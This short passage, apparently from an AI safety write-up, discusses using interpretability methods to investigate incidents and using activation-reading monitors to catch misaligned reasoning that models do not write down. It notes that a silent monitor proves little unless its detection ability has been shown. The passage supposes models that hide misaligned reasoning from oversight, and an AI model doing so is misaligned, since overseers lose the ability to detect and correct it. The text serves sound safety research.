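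The available methods are well suited to investigating incidents, because the behaviour has already occurred. Researchers know that a mechanism for it must be present, and they can test each candidate on the full model. Anthropic also wants to monitor models for misaligned reasoning that they do not write down. A monitor that reads the full model's activations loses no information to pruning, but the lack of an alarm is evidence that a behaviour is absent only to the extent that researchers have shown the monitor would detect it.
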